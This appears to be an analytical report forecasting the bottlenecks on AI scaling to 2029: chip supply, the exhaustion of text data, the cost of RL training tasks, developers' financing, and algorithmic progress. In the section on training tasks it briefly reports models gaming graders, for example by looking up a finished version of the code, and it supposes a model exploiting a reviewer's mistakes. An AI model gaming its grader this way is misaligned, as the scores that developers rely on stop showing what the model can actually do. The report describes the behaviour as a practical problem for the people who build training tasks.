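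That second problem will be harder to solve. Heffernan notes in *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two* that ASML doesn't ship its most advanced lithography machines to China. Without them, the Chinese manufacturer SMIC has to print fine circuits in several passes, which is slower and more expensive. Epoch AI expects SMIC's processors to have about half as many transistors per square millimetre as TSMC's through 2030.

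Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 megawatts of power for computing. Its computing power is about 7% of that of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Horinger needs about 2,100 watts per H100-equivalent, compared with 1,500 at Amazon's New Carlisle site, so Huawei's weaker chips also use more electricity for the same amount of computing.

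Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*, a Spanish summary of Epoch AI's November report on the site, concludes that chips, not electricity, are China's bottleneck. It explains that Epoch AI estimated the site's power from the cooling equipment in satellite images, and the types of chips inside from Huawei's sales. The size of one data centre can't show whether chips are China's bottleneck, but there are signs of unused space. Only about 76% of the racks in the surrounding data-centre zone are reportedly occupied. One of Huawei's buildings was structurally almost complete in February 2025 but didn't start operating until May 2026. Huawei may have been waiting for chips, although the building also lacked some cooling towers at first and still had a crane over it in March 2026.

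The estimates of Huawei's production are stronger evidence, and based on them, China is unlikely to catch up on its own by 2030. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much HBM as Chinese factories could supply in 2028, which Epoch AI considers implausible, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's. Smugglers also bring in finished chips. Trade records are consistent with more than $3 billion worth reaching China through Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

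A change of policy could have a much larger effect. Selling China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could make itself until 2028 or 2029, according to CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, which argues for keeping export controls. But American approval wouldn't be enough, because Beijing has told Chinese technology companies to use Nvidia hardware only in their overseas operations, as Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects 12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* reports. A forecast of China's chip supply in 2029 therefore depends on both governments, and either could change its policy much faster than anyone could build a factory.

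## Forecasting training data

Companies can build more chip factories and power stations, but they can do little to increase the amount of text people have written. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) note in *Pre-training under infinite compute* that web text grows by about 3% a year, while the computing power used for pre-training, the main training run, has grown fourfold a year. If both trends continue, developers will eventually want more text than exists. Several forecasts estimate when this will happen.

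### Computing an exhaustion date

The forecaster estimates how much usable text there is, projects the size of the largest training sets, and finds the year in which the two are equal. If S tokens are usable, the largest training set has D tokens, and training sets grow by a factor of g each year, then

years until exhaustion = ln(S/D) ÷ ln g,

ignoring the slow growth of the stock. In 2024 the best-known forecast put the usable stock at about 300 trillion tokens. The largest training set with a published size was Llama 3's, at 15 trillion, and sets were growing 2.4-fold a year. The formula gives 3.4 years, or late 2027. The forecasters' own simulation gave a median of 2028.

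Because the exhaustion date depends on the logarithm of the stock, ten times as much text would delay it by only 2.6 years. The growth rate matters more. Epoch AI elsewhere estimates that language datasets grow 3.7-fold a year, which would bring the date forward to 2026.

### Why the date moved from 2024 to 2028

The forecast first appeared in *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022), which separated high-quality text from the rest. High-quality text meant books, news, scientific papers, Wikipedia and web pages that had passed some filter, such as readers' votes. The team revised the paper in 2024.

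| Forecast | Estimated stock | Median exhaustion date | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, high-quality text | 4.6–17 trillion words | 2024 | 2023–2025 |
| 2022, low-quality text | 70 trillion to 70 quadrillion words | 2032 or 2040 | 2028–2048 |
| 2024, public text adjusted for quality and repetition | 100 trillion to 1 quadrillion tokens | 2028 | 2026–2032 |

Low-quality text has two medians because the team projected demand in two ways. Extending the past growth of training sets gave a median of 2032, while calculating the amount of text that developers could train on gave 2040.

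Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) explain in a summary of the revised *Will we run out of data?* that two research findings changed the estimate. Carefully filtered web pages proved at least as good for training as books and papers, which increased the stock fivefold. Developers could also train on the same text several times with little loss, which added another factor of two to five. Together with smaller changes, this raised the central estimate from about 10 trillion tokens to 300 trillion. If the amount of text used for training grows 2.4-fold a year, a stock thirty times larger lasts 3.9 years longer, which accounts for almost all of the four-year shift.

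The first forecast failed because its definition of usable text was too narrow. Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion tokens, more than the forecast's central estimate for all the high-quality text in the world, which was 9 trillion words, or about 11 trillion tokens. *Will we run out of ML data?* (2022), a summary of the original paper, gave only a 20% chance that a lack of data would significantly slow the growth of training compute by 2040. The predicted dates for running out of data assumed that nobody would find better ways to use it, which the summary called unrealistic.

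### How much text a larger run would need

Training takes 6 FLOP per parameter per token, so a model with N parameters trained on 20 tokens per parameter, as the Chinchilla rule recommends, takes 120N² FLOP. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would train a model with about 41 trillion parameters on 820 trillion tokens, nearly three times the 2024 estimate of the usable stock. Using the same compute in other ways would require very different amounts of text.

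| Training plan for 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP | Parameters | Different tokens needed |
|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla rule | 41 trillion | 820 trillion |
| Same, with four passes over the text | 41 trillion | 200 trillion |
| Smaller model, 100 tokens per parameter | 18 trillion | 1,800 trillion |
| Sparse model, 20 tokens per parameter in total | 230 trillion, of which 7 trillion active | 4,600 trillion |
| Larger model, limited to 300 trillion tokens | 110 trillion | 300 trillion |

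Developers often train smaller models on more data because small models are cheaper to run. Meta trained the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 at about ten times the rule's recommended ratio of tokens to parameters. The 2024 revision estimates that training at five times the recommended ratio would exhaust the supply of data about a year sooner.

Sparse models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those count towards training compute. The row in the table assumes that 3.2% are active, as in Kimi K2.6. If such a model needs 20 tokens per active parameter, it needs no more text than an ordinary model trained with the same compute, but if it needs 20 per total parameter, it needs over five times as much. The Chinchilla rule comes from models that use all their parameters, so it doesn't show which ratio applies to sparse models.

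Repetition looks like an easy way out, but it may work less well for large models. In *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026) trained models of 14 million to 600 million parameters and measured how much a repeated token is worth compared with a new one. After r extra passes, its average value is

η = (R/r) × (1 − e^(−r/R)).

With few repeats, η is close to 1, so repeated text is nearly as good as new text. But all the repeats together are never worth more than R times the original text, and R shrinks as models grow. With 20 tokens per parameter, the fitted values give an R of about 2 for a model with 3 billion parameters but only 0.04 for one with 41 trillion, which means that even unlimited repetition would be worth only 4% more text for the larger model.

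The 4% figure is unreliable because it comes from applying the formula to a model almost 70,000 times larger than any in the experiment. Still, the direction of the effect is a problem for the 2024 estimate, which included a two- to fivefold increase from repeating data. Without repetition, the 300 trillion tokens would shrink to between 60 trillion and 150 trillion.

Better training methods might have the opposite effect. Kim and colleagues found that with standard methods, repeating the same text too many times makes a model worse. They prevented this by using up to 30 times the usual weight decay, a penalty on large weights that discourages memorising, and by averaging the predictions of several models. They estimate that standard methods would need about five times as much data to match their best result. Their main experiments used only 200 million tokens, about one four-millionth of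 the 820 trillion above, but they expect the gain to persist at larger scales.

The last row of the table matters most for the 2029 question. A developer short of text can always use up its computing power by training a larger model, and the 2024 summary estimates that this could yield gains equivalent to up to 100 times more compute before they level off. A shortage of text can therefore make a run of 2.5 × 10²⁹ FLOP less worthwhile, but not physically impossible. Judges would probably have to infer a data shortage from a developer's decision not to use chips it could afford.

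### The data wall of 2024

By late 2024, many people in the industry thought they had already reached the limit. OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever said at the NeurIPS conference that December that the field had reached "peak data" because there is only one internet. He expected pre-training as researchers knew it to end, and suggested that agents, synthetic data or more computation per answer might come next.

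His guess about what would follow was largely right. Three months earlier, OpenAI had released o1, which it trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics and coding problems with checkable answers. In this method, the model attempts a problem many times, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. In June 2025, *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* (Patel and AJ, 2025) credited this method with the rapid improvement of reasoning models. Training runs also kept getting larger, as with Grok 4.

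The gains were greatest where a computer can check the work. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), by researchers mostly at Google DeepMind, lists recent AI achievements, including mathematical results verified by a proof checker, faster algorithms, the translation of a 500,000-line program into another language, and the discovery of nearly a thousand security flaws in Linux. Biomedical hypotheses are a rare exception on the list because testing them takes laboratory work.

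Reinforcement learning has mostly supplemented training on web text rather than replaced it. A model learns nothing from attempting problems it never solves, so it first has to learn a good deal from text.

Synthetic text has a weaker record as a general substitute. Qin and colleagues also tested paraphrases of existing documents, and their fitted formula suggests these don't help models of 7 billion parameters or more. But a model with only 1.7 billion parameters wrote the paraphrases, and a stronger model might write more useful ones. Earlier work they cite found that training was five to ten times faster when about 30% of the training mix was rephrased text. That speedup doesn't show how much a model could eventually learn from the same documents. Meta used synthetic data for narrower purposes in Llama 3.1, such as teaching the model to handle long documents and use tools.

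OpenAI has licensed text from publishers including The Atlantic, TIME and Vox Media, as Epoch AI noted in its 2024 scaling study. Such deals can improve the quality of training data, but they can't add much volume. According to the 2024 revision, even adding all the text on closed social media platforms and in private messages would raise the total to about 3 quadrillion tokens. This would delay exhaustion by about a year and a half, and using this text would badly violate people's privacy.

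Paying people to write ordinary text is also impractical. Ten million people typing eight hours a day would produce about 70 trillion words a year, and their wages would total hundreds of billions of dollars. Commissioned data make economic sense only if each page improves a model far more than a typical web page does.

### Tasks as the scarce data

Developers now buy that kind of data as tasks for reinforcement learning. Each task has an instruction and a grader that scores the result. The model works on the task in an environment, such as a copy of a website or a folder of code. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at companies that make or use these environments, and concluded in an Epoch AI newsletter that creating them had become a key bottleneck.

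| Item | Typical price |
|---|---|
| One task | $200–$2,000, rarely $20,000 |
| Copy of a simple website | about $20,000 |
| Detailed copy of a product such as Slack | about $300,000 |
| Supplier contract | often six or seven figures per quarter |
| Exclusive rights | 4–5 times the non-exclusive price |

Money alone doesn't seem to be the obstacle. SemiAnalysis counted more than 35 companies selling environments and reported that OpenAI had bought copies of hundreds of websites. At $20,000 each, a few hundred cost several million dollars, a tiny sum for OpenAI. Anthropic reportedly discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in a year, while OpenAI is projected to spend about $19 billion on computing for research and development in 2026.

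At the usual prices, a billion dollars would buy between 500,000 and 5 million RL tasks. *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* (Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu, 2025) estimates the cost of training on each one. If a model makes 64 attempts of 500,000 tokens each, at $15 per million tokens, using a task once costs $480 and using it five times costs $2,400. By that estimate, training on all the tasks five times would cost $1.2 billion to $12 billion.

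Writers at Mechanize, which sells training tasks, conclude that developers should pay a few thousand dollars for a good task, because a bad one wastes the computing power used to train on it. They estimate the cost of that computing power from the price xAI charged customers for Grok 4, which overstates the cost if xAI couldn't have sold all of it. But even if the true cost were half their estimate, saving $200 on a task that didn't work would make little sense.

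Bad tasks are common because models find ways to get a high score without doing the work. In a coding task, for example, the model may look up a later version of the program that already contains the solution. Preventing this takes many rounds of testing. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees said experts were fairly easy to find, but it was hard to manage them, check their work and make sure they weren't getting a language model to do it. One founder said this was what limited the company's revenue. If so, higher prices would increase supply only slowly, because someone still has to train and supervise the people who check the tasks. Some of this evidence comes from sellers, who benefit if buyers think good tasks are rare.

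Unlike text, a task also becomes less useful for training as models get better at it. If a model succeeds in 0.1% of its attempts, it has only a 6% chance of solving the task at least once in 64 tries. At a success rate of 2.5%, the chance is 80%, which helps explain why developers want tasks that models solve at least 2% or 3% of the time. Once the success rate reaches about 70%, they may discard the task and look for a harder one. Developers therefore need a continuous supply of new tasks as models improve.

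Supply varies greatly by field. Code and mathematics tasks are the most plentiful, but some interviewees thought demand for mathematics was falling because skill at it transfers poorly to other work. Demand is growing for office tasks, such as updating customer records, and for projects with many steps, but these are harder to grade. A program can pass every test and still be badly designed, and a business plan may take years to succeed or fail.

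Long projects also require very reliable environments. Ding and Wang (2026), two Alibaba researchers, point out in *Grounded Scaling* that if each step works with probability δ, a task with k steps works with probability δᵏ. At 99% reliability per step, a 100-step task would succeed 37% of the time. They argue that AI is running short of independent evidence that an answer is right, more than of text, and that commercial trading platforms could supply that evidence. Alibaba owns such platforms and would benefit if the researchers were right.

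Records of real projects could help, because they show how experts plan, make mistakes and correct them. But many of these records belong to the experts' employers. Some employers cooperate with AI developers, as the biology software company Benchling does with Anthropic. Others refuse; Amazon, for example, has blocked most AI agents from its site. There seems to be no public estimate of how many usable records exist or what they cost.

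Genewein and colleagues are more optimistic, and think models may overcome a shortage of good data fairly smoothly by practising in simulations and the real world. Much depends on whether AI models can judge work that has no automatic test. Reviewing a research paper is usually easier than writing one, so a model might be able to train on its own reviews. If it learns to exploit the reviewer's mistakes, developers will still need experts to check its work, and the supply of checked tasks will grow much more slowly than the supply of chips.

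### Evidence that data bind again

According to the 2024 summary, developers would spend more on data than on computing if data became the bottleneck. The figures for Anthropic and OpenAI suggest that data costs them less than computing. But this doesn't rule out a data shortage, since a cheap input can still be scarce, as packaging was in 2025.

A better test is to compare two training runs, one with twice as many good tasks and the other with twice as much computing power on the original tasks. If the extra tasks help much more, data are the tighter constraint on capability. Developers can run this experiment privately, but outsiders will probably have to rely on market signs. The clearest signs of a data shortage would be if prices for similar tasks rose several-fold while deliveries barely increased, or if a developer rented out research chips because it had too few good tasks to train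 on. The rise in chip rents during 2026 suggests a shortage of computing power instead.

Uneven progress would be weaker evidence of a data shortage. If models kept improving at code and mathematics but stalled at management or long scientific projects, despite much more training in the latter, a lack of checked work would be a likely cause. The training methods might also be at fault, so the evidence for a shortage would be stronger if a large new collection of expert work restarted progress.

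## Forecasting money and each developer's share of the world's chips

A developer can get more computing power when the world makes more chips or when it takes a larger share of them. The leading developers have been growing in both ways. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the world's AI computing power roughly tripled while OpenAI's grew about fourfold. Taking a larger share costs money, and it has to end eventually because no share can exceed 100%.

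### How long a developer can outgrow the world

Suppose a group of developers holds a share s of the world's computing power. If its own computing power grows by a factor g each year and the world's by a factor w, its share reaches S after

ln(S/s) ÷ ln(g/w) years.

In a May 2026 illustration, Epoch AI assumed that the top two developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, together held 20% of the world's computing power, and that their computing power kept quadrupling every year while the world's tripled. Their share would then rise by a third each year, reaching 40% after 2.4 years and 80% after 4.8. The trend could not last another full year, because they would then need 107% of the world's chips.

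Growth in other users' computing power would slow well before that. It could still grow 2.75-fold in the first year of the illustration, but only 1.5-fold in the year when the two developers' share rose from 60% to 80%. Google and Meta own about a third of the world's AI computing power, so OpenAI and Anthropic could hardly get beyond two-thirds unless those companies rented them a lot of chips.

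The timing depends heavily on the growth rates. The computing power of chips sold has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, so the world's total may now be growing more slowly than in the illustration.

| Developers' growth per year | World growth per year | Years from 20% to 40% | Years from 20% to 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | 3-fold | 2.4 | 4.8 |
| 4-fold | 2.5-fold | 1.5 | 2.9 |
| 3-fold | 2.5-fold | 3.8 | 7.6 |

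Epoch AI estimated that the two developers' actual share was 15–20% at the end of 2025. Starting from 20%, their share would reach two-thirds in early 2030 at the rates in the first row, but in mid-2028 at those in the second. Fourfold growth might therefore barely last until the end of 2029, or it might end more than a year earlier.

### The spending that fourfold growth would then require

Once the developers' share stops rising, their computing power can quadruple only if the world's does. The amount of new computing power installed each year then has to quadruple too. If a dollar buys p times as much computing power as it did a year earlier,

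yearly growth in capex = 4 ÷ p.

AI chips have historically become about 30% more cost-effective each year, which makes p equal to 1.3, so capex would have to grow 3.1-fold every year. The requirement may be somewhat lower. In 2025, the big cloud companies increased their capex by about 70% while newly installed computing power grew 2.7-fold, so each dollar seems to have bought about 1.6 times as much computing power as the year before. At that rate, capex would need to grow 2.5-fold every year. This estimate is rough because some of the cloud companies' capex has nothing to do with AI.

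Epoch AI suggests $1 trillion as a starting point for AI capex in 2027, which is close to 1% of world output. If capex then grew 2.5- to 3.1-fold a year, it would reach $6 trillion to $9.5 trillion in 2029. Epoch AI thinks this could happen only if AI had started to speed up economic growth dramatically. If capex instead kept growing 70% a year, it would reach $2.9 trillion in 2029, and new computing power would grow 2.2- to 2.7-fold a year.

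### How Anthropic borrowed almost $50 billion

A developer can rent a data centre instead of paying for all of it upfront. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that data centres cost $38 billion per gigawatt, so the 6 GW needed to keep training runs on trend would cost $228 billion. If a run used the site for seven months of a five-year life, its share of the cost would be about $27 billion. A developer that rents can therefore train a much larger model than one that builds on the same budget, provided that someone else will finance the site.

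According to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), Anthropic announced in November 2025 that it would invest $50 billion in American data centres and equipment, when its annualised revenue was less than $9 billion. Investors lent nearly that $50 billion, a lot of it in early 2026, before Anthropic's revenue jumped.

Most of the money is for chips. A company created for this one deal is borrowing $34.5 billion to buy more than 1 GW of Google's TPU systems and lease them to Anthropic for five years. The lease payments repay the lenders. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom, which supplies the chips, can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the equipment. The proceeds go first to the senior lenders, who provide $30 billion. Broadcom covers any shortfall on their loans, reportedly up to $29 billion. The junior lenders, who provide the other $4.5 billion, have no guarantee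 and get only what is left.

To see who would bear the loss, suppose Anthropic defaulted with the whole $34.5 billion outstanding:

| Sale of the equipment raises | Broadcom pays | Senior lenders lose | Junior lenders lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| $32 billion | nothing | nothing | $2.5 billion |
| $17 billion | $13 billion | nothing | $4.5 billion |
| nothing | $29 billion | $1 billion | $4.5 billion |

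Actual losses would probably be smaller, because the lenders release the money in about 16 stages as equipment arrives, and Anthropic repays it over time.

The interest rates reflect these risks, with the largest group of senior lenders getting 5.75% and the junior lenders 8.5%. Broadcom's guarantee is worth at most this gap of 2.75 percentage points to lenders, because part of the gap compensates the junior lenders for being repaid last. Anthropic could afford to pay the higher rate on the $24 billion borrowed at 5.75%, since the extra $660 million a year would be about 1% of its revenue at the level of late 2026. But the gap doesn't show whether anyone would have lent $24 billion without a guarantee, even at 8.5%.

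The buildings have separate loans. Developers at five sites borrowed $15.2 billion to build 1.43 GW of computing capacity, which they will rent to Fluidstack, a cloud company that leases it to Anthropic. Google has agreed to cover part of the loss if Fluidstack stops paying. At Lake Mariner, one of the sites, Google can either pay the missed rent and take over the lease or make a payment towards the debt. Lenders there still get 7.75% interest, perhaps because Google's promise takes effect only when the lease begins, and construction could run late.

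Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier computing power. Investors lent against revenue that Anthropic didn't yet have, which supports this conclusion.

### Guarantees that could disappear together

The deals also leave a lot of risk with a few suppliers. If demand for AI fell sharply, Anthropic might be unable to pay, used TPUs would sell for little, and Broadcom and Google would lose sales just as lenders asked them to honour their guarantees. Suppose Anthropic has a 10% chance of defaulting. If Broadcom had a 2% chance of being unable to pay whether or not Anthropic defaulted, the chance of both would be 0.2%. If Broadcom's chance rose to 25% when Anthropic defaulted, the chance of both would be 2.5%.

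Suppliers could stop offering new guarantees long before any borrower defaults. Broadcom and its partners hope to finance more than 20 GW for frontier developers through 2028. On the terms of the first deal, Broadcom would have to guarantee losses of up to roughly $580 billion, and its own lenders might object well before that. Nvidia also backs some of its buyers financially, and Observer's *Even Nvidia’s Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang’s Rubin Chips* (2026) reports that some of them could not buy its equipment otherwise. A fall in chip sales could lead all these suppliers to withdraw support within the same few months, which would stop projects at companies that had never missed a payment.

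Suppliers also own part of Anthropic. Amazon and Google together hold 28.4%, and seven suppliers, including Nvidia, Broadcom and TSMC, bought $26 billion of shares when it went public in November 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Stock Jumps 38% In Nasdaq Debut After Record $107.3B IPO* (2026). But the public offering itself raised $81.3 billion, so Anthropic can also raise large sums without a supplier's guarantee. The danger is greater for a developer that loses money or can't sell shares on good terms.

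### Committing before demand is known

Larger projects also require investors to commit earlier. In September 2025, Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimated how long it takes to get computing power at different scales:

| A developer's investment in computing | Main task | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | renting chips | almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | buying chips | about 6 months |
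| $3 billion | building a data centre | 1–2 years |
| $10 billion to $30 billion | building a very large data centre or power plant | 2–3 years |
| $30 billion | upgrading a chip factory | 2 years |
| $300 billion | building an advanced chip factory | 4–5 years |

Lead times grow by about a year for every tenfold increase in scale. The post argues that cautious investors will expand in steps, waiting to see what each step earns before paying for the next, so longer lead times slow growth. OpenAI had about $15 billion worth of computing, growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, it would reach $1 trillion around 2030, but Epoch AI expected longer lead times to delay this to around 2035.

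A simple calculation gives a similar delay. Each 2.2-fold increase in investment takes about four months longer than the previous one. Five such increases would bring OpenAI's investment to about $770 billion. That would take five years on the old trend, but about ten years (1.3 + 1.7 + 2.0 + 2.4 + 2.7) if each increase had to wait for the one before.

So far developers haven't waited. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on computing in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. By late 2026 Anthropic had about $900 billion of purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. Epoch AI acknowledged in the post that faster construction or better ways of predicting returns could weaken its argument. Epoch AI also seems to have underestimated how willing investors were to pay for several steps at once.

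Companies can still guess wrong, and the possible error grows with the lead time. Suppose a company expects demand to triple every year, but it only doubles. If the company orders capacity one year ahead, a third of it will be idle. If it orders three years ahead, it will prepare for 27 times today's demand and get 8 times, leaving 70% idle. It may still have to pay for the idle capacity. Many of Anthropic's agreements, for instance, are non-cancelable or charge for capacity whether or not it is used, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026).

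Ordering too little computing is also costly. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that some competitors take too much risk and that Anthropic spends somewhat less than they do. Kim, in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*, replied that underestimating demand would hurt Anthropic. Underestimating demand did cost Anthropic money in the third quarter of 2026, when it bought $5 billion of short-term computing and went from an operating profit of $974 million to a loss of $567 million (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). The loss was only about 3% of revenue, but that figure excludes any sales Anthropic missed for lack of chips.

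### Revenue and spending in late 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI are in very different financial positions.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $17 billion | about $10 billion |
| Operating loss, third quarter of 2026 | $0.6 billion | $13.5 billion |
| Cash and similar holdings | $132 billion in June, before its share sale | over $100 billion in September |

Anthropic's computing costs fell from 201% of revenue in the first half of 2025 to 55% a year later, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). Of its commitments, $70.7 billion were due in the 12 months from the end of September. It could cover this with the $132 billion of cash and short-term investments reported in Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus*, without using the $107 billion from its November share sale.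 Money is therefore very unlikely to limit Anthropic in 2027.

Anthropic's ability to meet its later commitments depends on revenue growth. If the remaining $830 billion fell due evenly over nine years, Anthropic would pay about $92 billion a year. To keep computing costs at 55% of revenue, it would need about $168 billion in annual revenue, compared with $68 billion at the third-quarter rate.

OpenAI has less financial room. The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) reports that the company expects to burn $45 billion in cash in 2026, about 80% more than it had forecast earlier. CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026) reports that it expects to burn another $40 billion in 2027, even though it forecasts that revenue will triple to $105 billion. If revenue only doubled to $70 billion and costs stayed the same, OpenAI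 would burn $75 billion in 2027, which is most of its cash.

Raising more money has become harder. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI Faces Financial Difficulties* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that OpenAI cut the target for its current funding round from $30 billion to $20 billion and its valuation from $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion. It had raised only about $15 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI revoit ses chiffres à la hausse* (2026). Meanwhile, Stan's *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (2026) reports that OpenAI told investors in February that its computing would cost around $600 billion, but that the figure had risen to $856 billion in a July presentation.

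The cloud companies that build for both developers may also run short of money. In June 2026 Epoch AI projected that the combined capex of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. After that, they would have to borrow, sell shares or use their savings to keep expanding. Meta was seeking up to $95 billion from a share sale in late October, while borrowing costs were rising and technology shares were falling, according to *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* (2026).

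### Signs that money has become the limit

If money were the limit, developers would want chips and powered buildings that were available at normal prices but be unable to pay for them. Lenders would refuse to lend without a guarantee or demand interest rates far above the 8.5% on Anthropic's junior loans. Developers would sell shares for less than they had planned, give up capacity they had reserved, or cut their spending while suppliers still had stock.

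Some of these signs appeared in November 2026. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden surplus of Nvidia hardware. NOWnews' *AI算力市場變天？*, a Taiwanese summary, says one provider saw multi-year rents for some advanced chips fall by 30–40% within weeks. Hourly B200 rents fell 8.8% between 8 and 24 November. At one trading event for chip rentals, 59% of participants wanted to sell capacity and 23% wanted to buy. In The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*, brokers said some AI start-ups were quietly trying to rent out servers they had reserved.

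A new American export rule explains at least part of this. Since 19 November, data centres in countries such as Malaysia and Singapore have needed a licence to buy advanced chips if they serve many Chinese customers. Mint's *US closed cloud loophole for China* reports that operators who had bought thousands of B300s for such customers then looked for other buyers. The rule would lower prices elsewhere even if developers had plenty of money. Weaker demand would also lower prices, and start-ups no longer needing their servers is a sign of weaker demand rather than a shortage of money.

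Other evidence suggests that computing power was still scarce. Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said on 17 November that customers renewing multi-year rentals of older chips had agreed to pay up to twice the original rate. She has an interest in sounding confident, and long contracts take time to reflect a change in the market. Nvidia forecast $130 billion of revenue for its next quarter, up from $115.8 billion, but that quarter has an extra week, so revenue per week would rise only about 4%.

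The surplus is more likely to be a local glut than proof that money has become the limit for frontier developers. OpenAI would be the clearest test, because it has ambitious plans and a growing cash deficit. If it cut back its computing plans in 2027 for lack of funds while sellers were still offering Blackwell chips below October's prices, the best explanation would be that money had become its limit.

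## How much a shortage of one input slows progress

A shortage of chips slows progress only a little if better algorithms or more research labour can make up for it, and a great deal if they can't.

### What better algorithms contribute

Researchers measure the effect of better methods as algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when a developer needs half as much training compute to reach the same capability. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. If training compute quadruples and efficiency triples in a year, effective compute grows 12-fold.

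If a chip shortage cuts the growth of training compute from fourfold to twofold a year and efficiency still triples, effective compute grows sixfold a year instead of twelvefold. Capability tends to rise with the logarithm of effective compute, and ln 6 is 28% less than ln 12, so progress slows by about 28%. But if efficiency improves only because compute is growing, its exponential growth rate halves along with that of compute, and progress slows by 50%.

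Estimates of how fast efficiency improves vary widely. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* estimates 1.6-fold a year when the training data and model size stay the same. A widely cited 2024 estimate for pre-training is threefold a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* has a best guess of tenfold a year for all training, with an 80% range of 2- to 50-fold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) finds 16- to 60-fold a year for matching a capability that another model has already reached. If efficiency grew tenfold a year regardless of compute, the chip shortage above would slow progress by only 19%.

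Much of this improvement may come from better data, so a shortage of training tasks could show up as slower algorithmic progress. Some may also depend on larger training runs. An earlier study credited better algorithms with a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested the main innovations on small models and could explain less than a tenfold gain. They estimated that other innovations contributed less than another tenfold gain.

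Larger experiments explained much of the gap. The Transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as the older LSTM at 10¹⁵ FLOP, but 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. If the advantage keeps growing, developers get most of it only by training larger models, so a compute shortage would slow algorithmic progress too. The evidence is limited because the team extrapolated to 10²³ FLOP from runs of at most 10¹⁸. Epoch AI also notes that models improved in the year to February 2026 without much growth in training compute, which better data would explain more easily than an advantage that grows with scale.

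### More researchers with the same chips

To find better algorithms, researchers need computing power for experiments. Economists describe how far labour can replace it with a constant-elasticity production function, a weighted version of the formula used earlier for plant nutrients. With computing power K and research labour L,

research output = [γKⁿ + (1 − γ)Lⁿ]^(1/n), where n = 1 − 1/σ.

Here γ is the weight of computing power and σ is the elasticity of substitution. At σ = 1 the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1 − γ).

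Suppose both inputs start at 1 with equal weights, and labour rises tenfold while the other input stays at 1. At σ = 0.5, n is −1 and output is 1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5/10), or about 1.8. Unlimited labour would remove only the second term in the brackets, so output can never exceed 2.

| Elasticity σ | Output with 10 times the labour | With 1,000 times | With unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
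| 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | no limit |
| 2 | 4.3 | 266 | no limit |

Equal weights probably overstate labour's contribution. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) estimates that computing accounts for about two-thirds of research spending at leading AI companies. With that weight and σ = 1, ten times the labour would multiply output by only 2.2, while halving computing power would reduce it by 37%.

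### Two estimates from the same data

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates σ for AI research using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. The data contain 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. When compute gets cheaper relative to wages, a company that minimises its costs uses more of it per researcher, and σ can be estimated from the size of this shift. With compute measured as raw computing power, the estimate is σ = 2.58, which implies that labour and compute are easy to substitute for each other.

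They then replaced computing power with the number of experiments a company could run at the size of its largest models, and the estimate fell to −0.10. Their model does not allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

A simplified example shows how the same history can produce both answers. Suppose wages stay constant, the price of a FLOP falls to a tenth, and a company uses 100 times as much research compute per researcher. A tenfold change in relative price has caused a hundredfold change in use, so σ = 2. But suppose the largest training run has also become 100 times bigger. An experiment of that size costs ten times as much as before, yet the company still runs as many per researcher. It hasn't replaced any experiments with labour despite their higher cost,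 so σ = 0.

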